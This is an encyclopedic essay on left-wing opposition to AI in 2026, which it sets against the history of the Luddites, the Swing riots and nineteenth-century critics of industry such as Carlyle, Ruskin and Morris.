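# Opposition to AI on the political left, and earlier movements against modern technology

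## What it means to oppose technology from the left

Many writers, campaigners and politicians on the political left, from socialists and greens to social democrats and progressive liberals, oppose artificial intelligence (AI) and the companies that build it. In September 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced plans for a law that would permanently ban the most powerful kind of AI. In November *Socialists and AI* (Lee, 2026) urged left-wing writers and organisers to refuse AI in their own work. Critics of this opposition, some of them on the left, think it is self-defeating and compare it to older campaigns against machines, especially that of the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machinery between 1811 and 1816. *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) accused the movement of refusing to engage seriously with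 the subject. Bracy, a progressive, agreed in *The Critics are Right* that the left could lose the political battle over AI.

### Four objections

Left-wing criticism of AI is so varied that the New York Times column *The left need sharper AI politics* likened it to "a collection of irritable mental gestures in search of a consistent theme". Some of the disorder comes from confusing four objections that have different grounds and call for different remedies.

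A person may object to a technology itself, believing that nobody should build it, whoever owns it and whatever its purpose. Sanders and Casar take this view of superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human ability at nearly every mental task. Leigh Phillips reports in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) that their bill would ban its development, pause other advanced research until the US has a strict safety regime, and direct the government to seek international treaties. A permanent ban would apply to public laboratories as well as private ones.

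Other critics object to who owns AI. In Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026), Peter Dorman proposes placing it under purpose trusts, which would put a chosen public purpose ahead of profit. Dorman objects to shareholder ownership, and the models could remain in use under his proposal.

Some critics object to how people use a technology. The journalist Brian Merchant has interviewed hundreds of workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026) argues that bosses use AI as leverage to deskill those workers and make their jobs less secure. Someone who objects for this reason might welcome the same software in a cancer clinic.

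Finally, some critics deny that AI works as its sellers claim. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in their 2025 book *The AI Con* that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, amount to elaborate autocomplete. Unlike the other objections, this is a factual claim about what machines can do, so a better machine can disprove it.

The distinction between ownership and use is the hardest to maintain. In *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders imagine an AI assistant for a doctor. It could give the doctor more time to listen to each patient, or the managers of the practice could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. The software is the same in both cases, and they say that market incentives determine which happens. On that account, a bad use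 results from the form of ownership, and a rule against the use alone would leave the incentive for it in place. A trade unionist could reply that contracts and labour law have often restrained owners without replacing them.

In practice, critics combine these objections. Lee ties AI to capitalism, condemns the scraping of private data, denies that AI is intelligence, and asks readers to refuse it. Labels can also mislead. Despite its title, Zhao Levi's *Anti-AI Manifesto* spends much of its length imagining what AI could do for a liberated society, and Chapman (2026), in *AI Socialism*, identifies the manifesto's real enemy as the arrangement of ownership and power. A demand doesn't reveal the reason for it either. Senator Sanders has also called for a moratorium, a temporary legal halt, on building data centres. Although this looks like opposition to the technology itself, his stated purpose,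 quoted in City Journal, was that the benefits should reach everyone and "not just the wealthiest people on Earth".

Some criticisms of AI are hard to combine. If a language model only strings likely words together, it is difficult to see how its successors could threaten humanity. But a critic can consistently argue that AI works badly and that it will put people out of work. As Butterick points out in *Extinction-level capitalism*, AI can displace workers without matching their output, provided that executives believe it does.

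### Machinery as liberation and machinery as control

The left has inherited two views of machinery, and Karl Marx is a source of both. In an 1859 preface, Marx argued that a society's productive forces (its tools, machines, skills and knowledge) grow until existing property relations hold them back, and that an era of social revolution then begins. A socialist who accepts this theory has a reason to want industry to advance even under capitalism, because industrial growth creates the wealth a freer society will need.

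Marx took the idea furthest in the "Fragment on Machines", a passage in the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857 and 1858. Capitalists compete by replacing labour with machines. As they do, output depends less on hours worked and more on accumulated science, which Marx called the "general intellect", and workers supervise production instead of doing it directly. Yet under capitalism, labour time remains the measure of value. Once direct labour is no longer the main source of wealth, Marx wrote, "labour time ceases and must cease to be its measure", and production based on exchange value breaks down. People then have free time to develop their abilities.

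Later enthusiasts for automation have relied heavily on these few pages. According to *General Intellect*, the manuscript became effectively available in German only in 1953, and the Italian workerists, a Marxist current, were the first to read it as a forecast of an economy in which abstract knowledge is the main productive force. *On the origins of Marx’s general intellect* traces the English phrase to the British campaign for mass education in the 1820s and gives it a similarly hopeful meaning, as social knowledge that weakens the hold of capital. Spence (2019) disagrees in *Marx against Marx*, arguing that the passage is mainly about fixed capital (plant and machinery) and is out of step with the rest of Marx's thought. The heading "Transposition of powers of labour into powers of capital" in *The Fragment on Machines* gives this less hopeful reading some support, since it describes capital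 taking over the powers of labour.

Lenin approached machinery through state planning, and he expected the revolution to change who owned industry while keeping its techniques. In December 1920 he told the Congress of Soviets that communism was Soviet power plus the electrification of the whole country, and the congress approved a plan for a network of power stations. He had also urged Soviet industry to try the methods of Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who broke jobs into timed and prescribed motions.

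Western leftists revived the hope in the 2010s, but looked forward to leisure rather than heavy industry. In *Inventing the Future* (2015), Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams called for full automation and a universal basic income. According to Kayser-Bril's *Why left-wing parties are not pushing for GenAI*, they wanted the left to adopt faster replacement of human labour as a political project. Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) extended the case to cheap solar power, gene editing and asteroid mining, which he expected to end scarcity. The slogan is older than the book, and Boing Boing's *AOC feints towards fully automated luxury communism* (2019) described it as a half-serious name for abundance through automation, provided that workers share the proceeds.

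The politician in that headline was Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a democratic socialist newly elected to Congress from New York. In a transcript from The Intercept (2019), an entrepreneur asks her how people will earn a living once machines take millions of jobs. She answers that nobody should feel nervous about a toll collector no longer having to collect tolls. People fear automation, she says, because "if you don't have a job, you are left to die". She mentions taxing corporations on their robots, and imagines people using the time they gain for study, art and invention.

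All of these writers and politicians attached the condition that the public must control the machines or share in what they produce. A socialist who welcomed automation in 2015 and opposes the AI companies today may not have changed position, because that condition has not been met. Williams told Kayser-Bril that a left-wing version of full automation would require AI to be under popular control, presumably through a state or a supranational body. People who would ban the technology no matter who owned it depart from this tradition. So do people who say AI cannot do the work, because they doubt the productivity that the promise of automation depends on.

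The other inheritance begins with the long chapter on machinery in the first volume of *Capital* (1867). Marx described factories in which the worker serves the machine, and wrote that one could compile a history of inventions made solely to arm capital against strikes. But he argued that a machine in itself shortens and lightens labour, whereas under capital it lengthens the working day and makes work more intense. He mocked economists who treated any complaint about "the capitalistic employment of machinery" as an attack on "machinery itself". Lee opens an essay that tells socialists to refuse AI with those lines, which is odd because Marx was denying in them that he opposed the machine.

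Harry Braverman, an American who had worked as a coppersmith, turned the chapter into a theory of modern employment in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). His central term was deskilling. Managers, following Taylor, study what skilled workers know, gather that knowledge in a planning office, and hand back simple tasks that cheaper and more replaceable people can do. Machinery completes the transfer because the plan is built into it. Braverman thought the Soviet Union had copied this organisation of work along with the factories. Later sociologists of work objected that employers often leave workers some discretion because they need their cooperation, and that new machines create skilled jobs as well as destroying them. In their view, deskilling is one strategy among several, and evidence from a particular workplace is needed to show whether managers there have followed it.

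The historian David Noble offered such evidence for machine tools. After the Second World War, engineers could automate a lathe by recording a machinist's movements and playing them back, or by having programmers write the instructions away from the shop floor. American industry chose the second method. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* concludes from Noble's work that when capital had a choice of technologies, it favoured those that moved knowledge from workers to management, even if they were less efficient. If that is right, the objection to how a machine is used also applies to how it is designed, and taking it over unchanged may not be enough.

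### Whether a machine can have politics

In "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), the American political theorist Langdon Winner rejected the view that technology is neutral and serves good or bad ends depending on who uses it. He argued that technical objects can embody politics, meaning arrangements of power and authority among people, in two ways.

Sometimes the design of an object settles a dispute within a community. Winner's best-known example was some two hundred low overpasses on Long Island. He wrote that Robert Moses, the official who directed much of the region's public building from the 1920s, had specified them too low for buses and so kept poor and black New Yorkers away from the park at Jones Beach. A design can also have this sort of effect without anyone planning it. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that only large growers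 could afford. The harvester worked as intended, and its success reduced the number of Californian growers from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973 and eliminated some 32,000 jobs, according to figures that Butterick takes from Winner.

Winner argues that other technologies are political by nature, because they require a certain social order or are strongly compatible with one. The atomic bomb is the clearest case, since a state that has one must keep it under a rigid, centralised chain of command, even in a democracy.

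Later research has cast doubt on the story of the bridges, though Moses's intention remains uncertain. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, Joerges (1999) traced the story to Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses and found that it rested on two interviews, one with one of Moses's engineers and one with a regional planner who recalled noticing the low bridges decades after they were built. American parkways of the period already barred buses and other commercial vehicles, with a single exception near Washington, and visitors could reach the beaches by ordinary roads. Joerges concluded that Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to. This does not fully refute the charge, since politicians can repeal a traffic rule more easily than they can raise two hundred bridges. The urban historian Thomas Campanella measured the clearances in 2017 and found that those on Moses's Southern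 State Parkway were markedly lower than those on comparable parkways nearby.

Winner's wider argument does not depend on that example. His cases of the harvester and the bomb do not require a designer with a secret motive, and critics apply this part of the essay to AI. Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs in several suits against AI companies, calls AI an inherently political technology. He argues that if it works as intended, it will concentrate capital and strip many citizens of economic influence, and that they will soon lose political influence as a result. *Socialism After AI* examines commercial design decisions, such as presenting a model as a partner in conversation, which encourages attachment, and running it in distant data centres that only a few firms can afford. It criticises socialists for treating technology as a neutral set of tools that better institutions can simply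 take over.

Schneier and Sanders hold that the technical and social choices are related but can be made separately. They point to Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions trained on data licensed for the purpose, using public computers and hydropower. Apertus is good evidence that a different owner can remove the objections about data and energy. It does little to address Butterick's worry, because a publicly owned model can still replace a clerk. Which of these writers is right largely determines how much of the left's case against AI a change of ownership would answer.

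### Attitudes, arguments and party policy

The claim that "the left" opposes a technology is about the attitudes of many people, so testing it requires a survey with a representative sample. Many surveys record only respondents' party, however, and plenty of US Democrats are not on the left. A published argument gives a writer's reasons in full but doesn't show how many people share them. Evidence of a party's policy comes from its manifestos, bills and votes.

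People in this dispute often talk past one another for this reason. Kagan-Kans based the charge against the left largely on magazines, academics and podcast hosts, while *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* responded with polls and local campaigns. Both could be right, since a movement's intellectuals may dismiss a technology that its voters fear. A writer for Aftermath objected that every leftist they know loves high-speed rail or mRNA vaccines. That is a fair reply to the accusation of hating all technology, but it is evidence only about the writer's acquaintances.

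Party policy has lagged behind the essays. In March, *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) described a political divide over AI but found few leaders taking a strong stand. In August, Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) reported that proposals from the party's left had not won over other Democrats in Congress. When asked for even one small thing the party would do differently if it controlled Congress, Senator Ed Markey said it would hold hearings.

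German manifestos are similar. The Social Democrats wrote in 2024 that digital productivity gains should lead to shorter working hours, but Kayser-Bril found that the party had dropped the sentence from its 2025 platform. Die Linke, the party to their left, did call for the benefits of AI and robotics to be shared fairly, but at the very end of a 60-page manifesto. Tobias Woelki, who handles digital issues for Die Linke, said the party had campaigned on algorithmic discrimination, management and surveillance because these were more tangible.

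## The Luddites, 1811 to 1816

The original Luddites came from several textile trades in the English Midlands and North, and their grievances differed by trade. They had worked with fairly complex machines and tools all their lives, although people who call the left's AI critics Luddites usually mean that the critics fear machines and are bound to lose.

In Nottinghamshire, Derbyshire and Leicestershire, framework knitters, also called stockingers, made stockings and lace on hand-operated frames, a type of machine invented more than two centuries earlier. Most rented their frames from merchants called hosiers and worked at home or in small village shops. *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004) describes the knitters' complaint that hosiers were using wide frames to knit sheets of cheap fabric, which were then cut and sewn into stockings instead of being knitted in one piece. The knitters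 also objected to hosiers hiring "colts", workers who had not finished the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required.

The croppers of the West Riding of Yorkshire finished woollen cloth by trimming its surface with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds. The shearing frame mechanised this trimming. Another machine, the gig mill, raised the nap beforehand, although it had been illegal since the reign of Edward VI. Around Manchester, factory owners were using steam-powered looms to reduce the wages of skilled weavers.

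War with Napoleonic France made these conditions worse. Britain's Orders in Council barred trade with France and countries friendly to it, which closed export markets, while poor harvests raised food prices. Workers had few lawful ways to respond. Parliament had rejected the stockingers' request for regulation in 1778, and the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 had outlawed trade unions, as Smith recounts in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd*.

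### From Arnold to York

In February 1811 stockingers broke into workshops and disabled wide frames by removing the jack wires, which did little damage. On 11 March, after a peaceful gathering of knitters in Nottingham, raiders in the nearby village of Arnold smashed the frames instead. Attacks followed almost every night for several weeks, and the authorities arrested nobody. After a quiet summer and a bad harvest, the raids resumed in November in the name of a commander called Ned Ludd.

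Knitters and hosiers negotiated that December, partly through the Nottingham newspapers, but reached no agreement. According to a local statement quoted in Russell's *The Luddites* (1906), the magistrates' attempt to mediate "utterly failed" and annoyed the hosiers so much that nobody repeated it. The town voted £2,000 for a secret committee to find the culprits and excused it from accounting for the money. By the end of February 1812, according to Russell, the frame-breakers had destroyed 624 frames.

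According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the government sent 900 cavalry and 1,000 infantry to Nottingham between 14 November and 9 December 1811. The government eventually deployed about 12,000 troops against the Luddites. Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, notes that this force was much larger than the army Wellington took to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808.

Ministers also proposed the death penalty for frame-breaking. The existing maximum was fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. In the debate of 17 February, recorded in Hansard's *Frame Work Bill*, opponents objected that the courts had not yet convicted anyone under that law. They expected a harsher penalty to make witnesses even less willing to come forward. Sir Samuel Romilly, a campaigner against capital punishment, complained that MPs did not know whether the rioters were angry with their masters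 or with the machinery, and wanted a committee to find out first. The Frame Breaking Act nevertheless became law on 20 March 1812. It also required anyone who kept a hosier's frame at home to report damage to it within a day. MPs suspected that many of these people were helping the raiders.

By then the movement had spread to Yorkshire, where croppers had been attacking shearing frames since January, and to Lancashire and Cheshire, where crowds were raiding factories, often during food riots. In April a large attack on Rawfolds Mill in Yorkshire failed, and George Mellor and other Luddites murdered the mill owner William Horsfall.

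A special commission tried the Yorkshire prisoners in January 1813. The *Report of proceedings under Commissions of Oyer & Terminer and Gaol Delivery* covers the trials of sixty-four people. The authorities hanged seventeen. Luddite Bicentenary's *8th January 1813* (2013) describes the hanging of Mellor, William Thorpe and Thomas Smith on that day for Horsfall's murder. Fourteen others were hanged on 16 January for the Rawfolds attack and for raids on houses. Wikipedia's *Destruction of Stocking Frames, etc. Act 1812* estimates that roughly 60 to 70 Luddites were hanged while the act was in force. It finds no death sentences under the act itself, because judges preferred older laws. The act would have been little use against the croppers, since it protected stocking and lace frames and the machinery that supplied them with yarn.

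In 1814 Parliament replaced the death penalty for frame-breaking with transportation to a penal colony. Frame-breaking increased again that year and in 1816, when raiders wrecked lace machines in a factory at Loughborough. Parliament restored the death penalty in 1817.

### What they broke and what they demanded

In a declaration of 1 January 1812, which Marxists Internet Archive reprints as *A Luddite Manifesto in Nottinghamshire, 1812*, the stockingers claimed that a charter from Charles II entitled them to destroy any frame used to make goods deceitfully. They said they would break frames that produced certain "spurious articles", frames whose owners ignored the prices agreed in 1809 and 1810, frames that did not mark work according to its quality, and any frame whose operator was paid in something other than coin. These terms exempted hosiers who made sound, properly marked goods and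 paid the agreed prices in coin.

The threatening letters were similarly specific. In one that Russell transcribes, "Joe Firebrand" ordered three men to stop making two types of inferior fabric and gave them fourteen days to finish the work in hand. He threatened to burn their houses with turpentine, tar and gunpowder after that. At Kimberley, raiders destroyed frames because the man who held them was teaching the trade to people who were not apprentices. Smith quotes a letter of May 1812 that told a mill owner to raise wages or suffer the fate of Spencer Perceval, the prime minister, who had just been killed by an assassin with no connection to the Luddites. In a Luddite song in Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, the singers look forward to "full fashioned work at the old fashioned price".

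In the Midlands, the main target was the terms of work, but labour-saving machinery was also part of the grievance, even if many of the broken frames were of an old design. Hobsbawm's claim that the attacks there were not directed against new machinery at all seems too strong. Hansard records Lord Byron's defence of the stockingers in the House of Lords on 27 February 1812, in which he said that with one type of frame a single man did the work of many and left the others to starve. He added that the product was so poor that the trade called it "Spider work".

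Opposition to the machines themselves played a much larger part in Yorkshire. Better piece rates were little help to croppers whose jobs were eliminated by the shearing frame. A parliamentary committee reported in Hansard that armed bands there had singled out manufacturers who used the frames.

Binfield argues that machinery was not the primary cause of the movement, because the raids died down while the machines remained. By then the government had withdrawn the Orders in Council, food prices had fallen somewhat and some employers had made concessions. This is suggestive, but the government also used spies, soldiers and executions against the Luddites in the same months, so workers who still hated the machines would have had good reason to stop.

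### Bargaining, rights and wages

Hobsbawm, a Marxist historian, called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters scattered across many villages had no strike fund and could not easily stop others from taking their work. Breaking a frame halted production even if a replacement was willing to work, and the hosier who owned the frame bore the loss. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham reported that knitters were striking against one firm where most workers owned their machines, but that firms which rented out frames had complete control over their workers. He thought destroying the frames had perhaps been the best way to coerce those firms.

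The Luddites' method was already old. Hobsbawm found that eighteenth-century weavers and miners destroyed looms, cloth, pit machinery and even hayricks, choosing whatever would cost a particular employer most. He distinguished this from attacks on labour-saving machines, which he thought were rarer and more selective than is commonly believed. Rioters in Lancashire between 1778 and 1780 smashed large spinning jennies suitable only for factories, but spared those with twenty-four spindles or fewer. His account of machine-breaking as bargaining fits the stockingers better than the croppers, whom he recognised as unusually persistent opponents of machinery.

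In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), E. P. Thompson set out to rescue the Luddites and other defeated workers "from the enormous condescension of posterity". He conceded that their hostility to the new industry may have been backward-looking, but held that their aspirations "were valid in terms of their own experience". He saw Luddism as one episode in a process between 1780 and 1832 by which English working people came to see their interests as opposed to those of their employers and rulers.

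The stockingers' appeals to charters and apprenticeship law support the moral side of this, because they were claims about rights as well as wages. The political side is harder to establish. At York the court also convicted men of administering secret oaths, and Luddite Bicentenary's *12th January 1813* (2013) quotes the judge accusing them of binding others to a society meant to disturb the public peace. That is evidence of organisation, but not of how many croppers wanted a revolution. Thompson's reviewer in The New York Review of Books raised a similar difficulty about the whole book, asking how much the activities of an articulate minority can reveal about the formation of a class.

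Workers plainly gained from industrialisation in the long run, but economic historians disagree about how long the gains took to arrive. Thompson's survey of the debate shows that the two sides were closer than they sounded. T. S. Ashton, an optimist, and Hobsbawm, a pessimist, agreed that real wages fell during the Napoleonic Wars. Ashton thought conditions improved after 1821, while Hobsbawm would not vouch for any marked general rise before the mid-1840s. Ashton guessed that the winners outnumbered the losers, but he counted the hand-loom weavers among the losers. On Hobsbawm's dating, a stockinger who was twenty-five in 1812 would have been in his late fifties before wages in general clearly rose.

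Thompson added that average consumption could rise while people's lives got worse. Coal miners earned more in real terms in 1840 than in 1790, but they worked longer and harder, and many were worn out before forty. A Luddite could therefore have been right to expect mechanisation to make his own life worse, even though it made his grandchildren richer.

### A statistical test from 1830

Hunger, war and new machinery reached the Luddite districts at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the unrest the machines caused. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, studied a later rising, the Captain Swing riots, in which they could partly separate these causes. The riots, named after another mythical leader, began in Kent in August 1830. Farm labourers and village craftsmen in 45 counties took part in more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking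 and attacks on authorities. Many of them hated the threshing machine, which separated grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive.

The two economists identified threshing machines from advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and from official surveys of agriculture, then compared the results with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. The probability of a riot was 13.6 per cent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 per cent in parishes with one or more. After allowing for differences in population, occupation and distance from the first riot, they found that each recorded machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 additional riots, compared with an average of about 0.31 riots per parish.

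This correlation could mislead in either direction. Farmers who feared a riot might have avoided buying a machine, for example. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrumental variable, a factor that should have affected riots only through its effect on the purchase of machines. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers preferred to grow wheat on light soil rather than heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines, and they also had fewer riots in 1830 to 1832. Before 1830, the amount of clay made no detectable difference to unrest. Using only the variation in machines that soil could predict, Caprettini and Voth estimated that one extra machine caused 6.4 to 6.6 additional riots.

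That figure needs careful reading, because most machines never appeared in a newspaper. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of them had published an advertisement mentioning one. If each recorded machine stands for several unrecorded ones, the effect of a single machine must be much smaller, and possibly less than one riot. The method also assumes that wheat-growing parishes did not differ in some other way that made them riotous in 1830. The paper found no such difference in population, occupations, poor relief or earlier unrest, but it could not check everything.

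Even so, this is good evidence that labour-saving machinery contributed to the unrest, though it does not show that machinery was enough by itself. The association between machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where displaced labourers could look for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land where labourers had once kept animals. Caprettini and Voth treat these comparisons as suggestive because they could not use the soil method on the smaller groups of parishes. In an article for the American Economic Association, Voth concluded that governments should allow the machines and use the welfare system to protect those who lose by them.

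### From insult to adopted name

Nobody has established whether Ned Ludd was a real person. The *Nottingham Review* reported in 1811 that he was a Leicestershire apprentice who had smashed a stocking frame with a hammer, and Smith thinks he probably existed. The scholar Steven Jones regards him as "a collective popular invention".

The movement's defeat turned Ludd's name into an insult. Brian Merchant, whose book *Blood in the Machine* (2023) retells the risings as a revolt against an early form of Big Tech, blames the government and its influence over newspapers. *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally* (DJangi, 2025) quotes him as saying that the state tried to make the Luddites look foolish and that the meaning stuck because they lost. Historians also helped the insult last. Hobsbawm wrote his essay partly in reply to an otherwise excellent 1950 book that had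 dismissed Luddism as pointless and frenzied. During the British miners' strike of the 1980s, opponents called the union leader Arthur Scargill a "pithead Luddite", although his dispute was over jobs and pits.

By the 1990s, some critics of technology called themselves Luddites. The present revival is more closely tied to labour. Gavin Mueller, a media scholar, subtitled his book *Breaking Things at Work* "The Luddites Are Right About Why You Hate Your Job". He told DJangi that the Luddites took pride in their work and objected to shoddy goods, and that he often thinks of them when he sees text and images made by AI. He also called the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike "a classic Luddite struggle".

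Politicians still avoid being called Luddites. In May 2026 Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, told graduates at Wesleyan University to resist efficiency, then assured them that he was not a Luddite. In Salon that July, Andi Zeisler took this as proof of how well a long smear campaign had worked and called on people to reclaim the word.

Binfield rejects "Luddite" both as an insult and as a label people adopt for themselves, because both uses ignore the particular conditions of the 1810s. That reasoning would rule out nearly every historical comparison, but some modern uses are certainly loose. DJangi writes that PauseAI, a campaign group that warns of human extinction, has taken up the Luddite mantle. The stockingers had no comparable fear of their frames, and most wanted to keep using them. An illustrator who objects to cheap, inferior images and falling fees has a better claim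 to the name.

### Whether the backlash must fail

The Luddites are also the main example in Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail*. The article begins with Filippo de Strata, a Venetian monk and scribe who asked the Doge in the 1470s to act against the printing press, and continues through complaints about newspapers, radio and television. It argues that the Luddites lost because a new technology threatens a minority and offers cheaper goods to almost everyone else. Active Luddites never numbered more than the low thousands, in a country with as many as a million textile workers. The article predicts that AI will follow the same course, because junior lawyers will lose work and everyone else will pay lower legal fees.

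Whether the Luddites failed depends on what counts as failure. Transformer says that very few groups of workers have ever managed to block a technology entirely in the long run. This is probably true, but the stockingers wanted agreed prices, sound goods and enforcement of the apprenticeship laws, not a complete block. They mostly failed to get these too, although Binfield records some concessions on wages and the use of machines.

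Other machine-breakers did better. Hobsbawm accepted that riots could not stop industrial capitalism as a whole, but he found that they often secured a wage rise or a delay. For someone in mid-career, a delay of twenty years may be as good as a victory. The Northumberland miners won a sizeable wage increase in the 1740s after burning pit machinery. In Wiltshire, attacks by cloth-finishers in 1802 postponed mechanisation for years. Hobsbawm judged the Swing rioters the most effective, because threshing machines did not return on anything like the old scale. Caprettini and Voth reported in the abstract of their working paper that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the riot areas, but they left this finding out of the published article.

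The choice of cases is a further weakness. Writing, printing, newspapers, radio, television and textile machinery all spread, which is why their opponents now look quaint. A fair test would choose contested technologies regardless of what became of them, and would have to include nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which several countries have restricted. Several of Transformer's examples are also complaints by individuals, such as a monk's letter to the Doge, and these are poor evidence of what organised movements such as trade unions or political parties can do.

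It is also unclear whether satisfied consumers drowned out the Luddites. Transformer accepts that living standards stagnated for decades, a period some economic historians call Engels' Pause, so the benefits are unlikely to have been obvious in 1812. It cites the large parliamentary majorities for repression as evidence that the Luddites had little outside support, but few working people could vote for that Parliament. Hobsbawm found widespread sympathy for machine-breakers, including among small employers who feared larger competitors, and wrote that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a single Luddite. In Yorkshire, an informer named Benjamin Walker did come forward.

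Transformer acknowledges that AI may differ importantly from earlier machinery because it threatens lawyers, doctors, accountants and writers. These groups are a larger share of the population than earlier victims of machinery and have far more influence over politics and the media. The croppers and stockingers had no legal unions and little or no voice in elections, so their defeat is weak evidence of how opponents who have both will fare.

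## Romantic and craft movements against industry, on the left and on the right

The Luddites objected to what machines did to their trades. Over the following century, writers whose own trades were not threatened broadened the complaint into a criticism of industrial life as a whole. Historians call much of this criticism antimodernism, the rejection of industrial, urban or bureaucratic life in favour of an older or simpler one. Both English socialists and German nationalists who wanted a nation without Jews drew on it.

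### Carlyle and Ruskin

The Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle named his period the "Age of Machinery" in *Signs of the Times* (1829). He wrote that machines had taken over the weaver's work and that even chickens were being hatched by steam. Carlyle accepted that machinery could feed, clothe and house people better, and he left economists to explain the growing gap between rich and poor. He cared more about habits of mind, and thought people had become "mechanical in head and in heart, as well as in hand". They now ran their schools, churches and charities by committee and prospectus, and expected a well-designed constitution to make them happy. Still, he saw no use in turning back, and hoped that mechanism would one day be a servant.

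Carlyle later looked to employers for a remedy. *Carlyle Notes* describes his ideal as a kind of neo-feudalism, in which "Captains of Industry" would give society meaning and direction.

The art critic John Ruskin argued that the modern taste for a perfect finish enslaved workmen. He made the case in a chapter of *The Stones of Venice* (1853), which Church Life Journal's *The Nature of Gothic and Modern Oblivion* reprints in part. A workman can learn to cut a straight line or copy a curve with complete accuracy, Ruskin wrote, but he hesitates and makes mistakes when asked to think of a better curve. An employer who wants flawless mouldings must therefore stop him thinking, which makes him a tool. Ruskin told his readers to see the accurate mouldings in their own rooms as signs of slavery, and the ugly goblins on old cathedrals as signs of the carver's freedom. Adam Smith had used a pin factory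 to praise the division of labour. Ruskin replied that the system divided the men themselves, until a man had only enough intelligence left to make the head of a nail.

Ruskin's remedy was for buyers to give up any convenience, beauty or cheapness that depended on degrading the workman. He also wanted to end the separation of thinkers from labourers, writing in *The Nature of Gothic* that "the workman ought often to be thinking, and the thinker often to be working".

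Medieval building accounts support this history less than Ruskin assumed. Large sites employed masons for wages, and many of these masons cut blocks to a master's template. Ruskin also made light of actual slavery when he called the English workman's condition a thousand times more bitter than that of "the scourged African". He was not a democrat either, and the free carver in his chapter acknowledges his own inferiority and obeys higher powers. Elsewhere Ruskin called himself both a Tory and a Communist, in each case "of the old school".

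### What Morris would keep

The designer and poet William Morris turned this argument into a socialist one. In his *Preface to The Nature of Gothic by John Ruskin* (1892), he recalled that Ruskin's chapter had seemed to point out a new road for the world. Earlier socialists such as Charles Fourier had also wanted work to be pleasant, but Morris thought they lacked Ruskin's idea that art expresses a person's pleasure in labour. Morris wanted the community to own the land, factories and machines, and did not expect buyers to bring that pleasure back by shopping more carefully.

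In a lecture of 1884, Morris said that work worth doing offers hope of rest, a useful product and pleasure in the work itself. He denied that labour-saving machines had given workers any of these. Employers used the machines to replace skilled people with unskilled ones, make jobs less secure and work the remaining hands harder. He expected the same machines, under common ownership, to reduce unattractive work to a very light burden. People would then probably use machinery less as they learned to enjoy handiwork. They might each practise three crafts and tend a machine for only a short part of the day. If a task remained a torment however briefly people did it, he thought they should leave it undone and go without the product. Morris admitted that people could finish sooner if they were content with hurried, dirty work, but he thought they would give up some leisure to make work attractive.

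His novel *News from Nowhere* (1890) describes an England that lives in this way after a revolution. In the chapter *On the Lack of Incentive to Labour in a Communist Society*, an old man named Hammond explains that "immensely improved machinery" does the work that would be irksome by hand, while people do without machines wherever handwork is a pleasure. Hammond admires the factory machines of the nineteenth century as wonders of skill and patience, and regrets only that their owners used them to make rubbish. People in the novel revived handicraft by choice, since machines could by then have done almost all necessary work.

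Morris was harsher in *The Revival of Handicraft* (1888), where he called machine production "altogether an evil" as a condition of life and said that it necessarily made things ugly. But in the same passage he called it indispensable for some time yet as a means of forcing better conditions on people. The remarks are compatible if he objected to a life centered on machines but could tolerate a smaller role for them. The essay ends by predicting that a society of equals would be the master of its machinery. Morris also turned Carlyle's compliment "Captains of Industry" into an insult, calling violent tyrants feeble tormentors compared with these men, who took the pleasure out of work.

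### Why the crafts became luxuries

Admirers of Ruskin and Morris formed the Arts and Crafts movement to revive good handwork, but they sold much of it to the rich, because a handmade chair took longer to make than a factory one and the customer had to pay for the extra hours. Morris complained in 1888 that one piece of furniture without the usual sham ornament cost as much as two with it.

His own business had the same problem. In an 1892 interview quoted in Labour Affairs' *What William Morris Has To Say*, he explained that he could offer his workmen pleasure in only part of their work, because if he had taught them to work wholly in the medieval manner, they could not have earned a living anywhere else. According to Labour Affairs, the firm survived only because of Morris's private fortune. Morris knew he was selling luxuries and disliked it. In a lecture, he had called art for a few rich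 people "a rag of luxury and folly".

C. R. Ashbee's Guild of Handicraft, a cooperative with workshops in the East End of London, sold its costly metalwork and furniture through a shop in Mayfair. In 1902 Ashbee moved the whole guild to Chipping Campden, in the Cotswolds. According to The Victorian Web, income from the craftwork fell disastrously from 1905, and the company had gone into liquidation by 1907. Cooper Hewitt, the New York design museum, attributes the failure to competition from polytechnic institutes that the London County Council had modelled on Ashbee's school.

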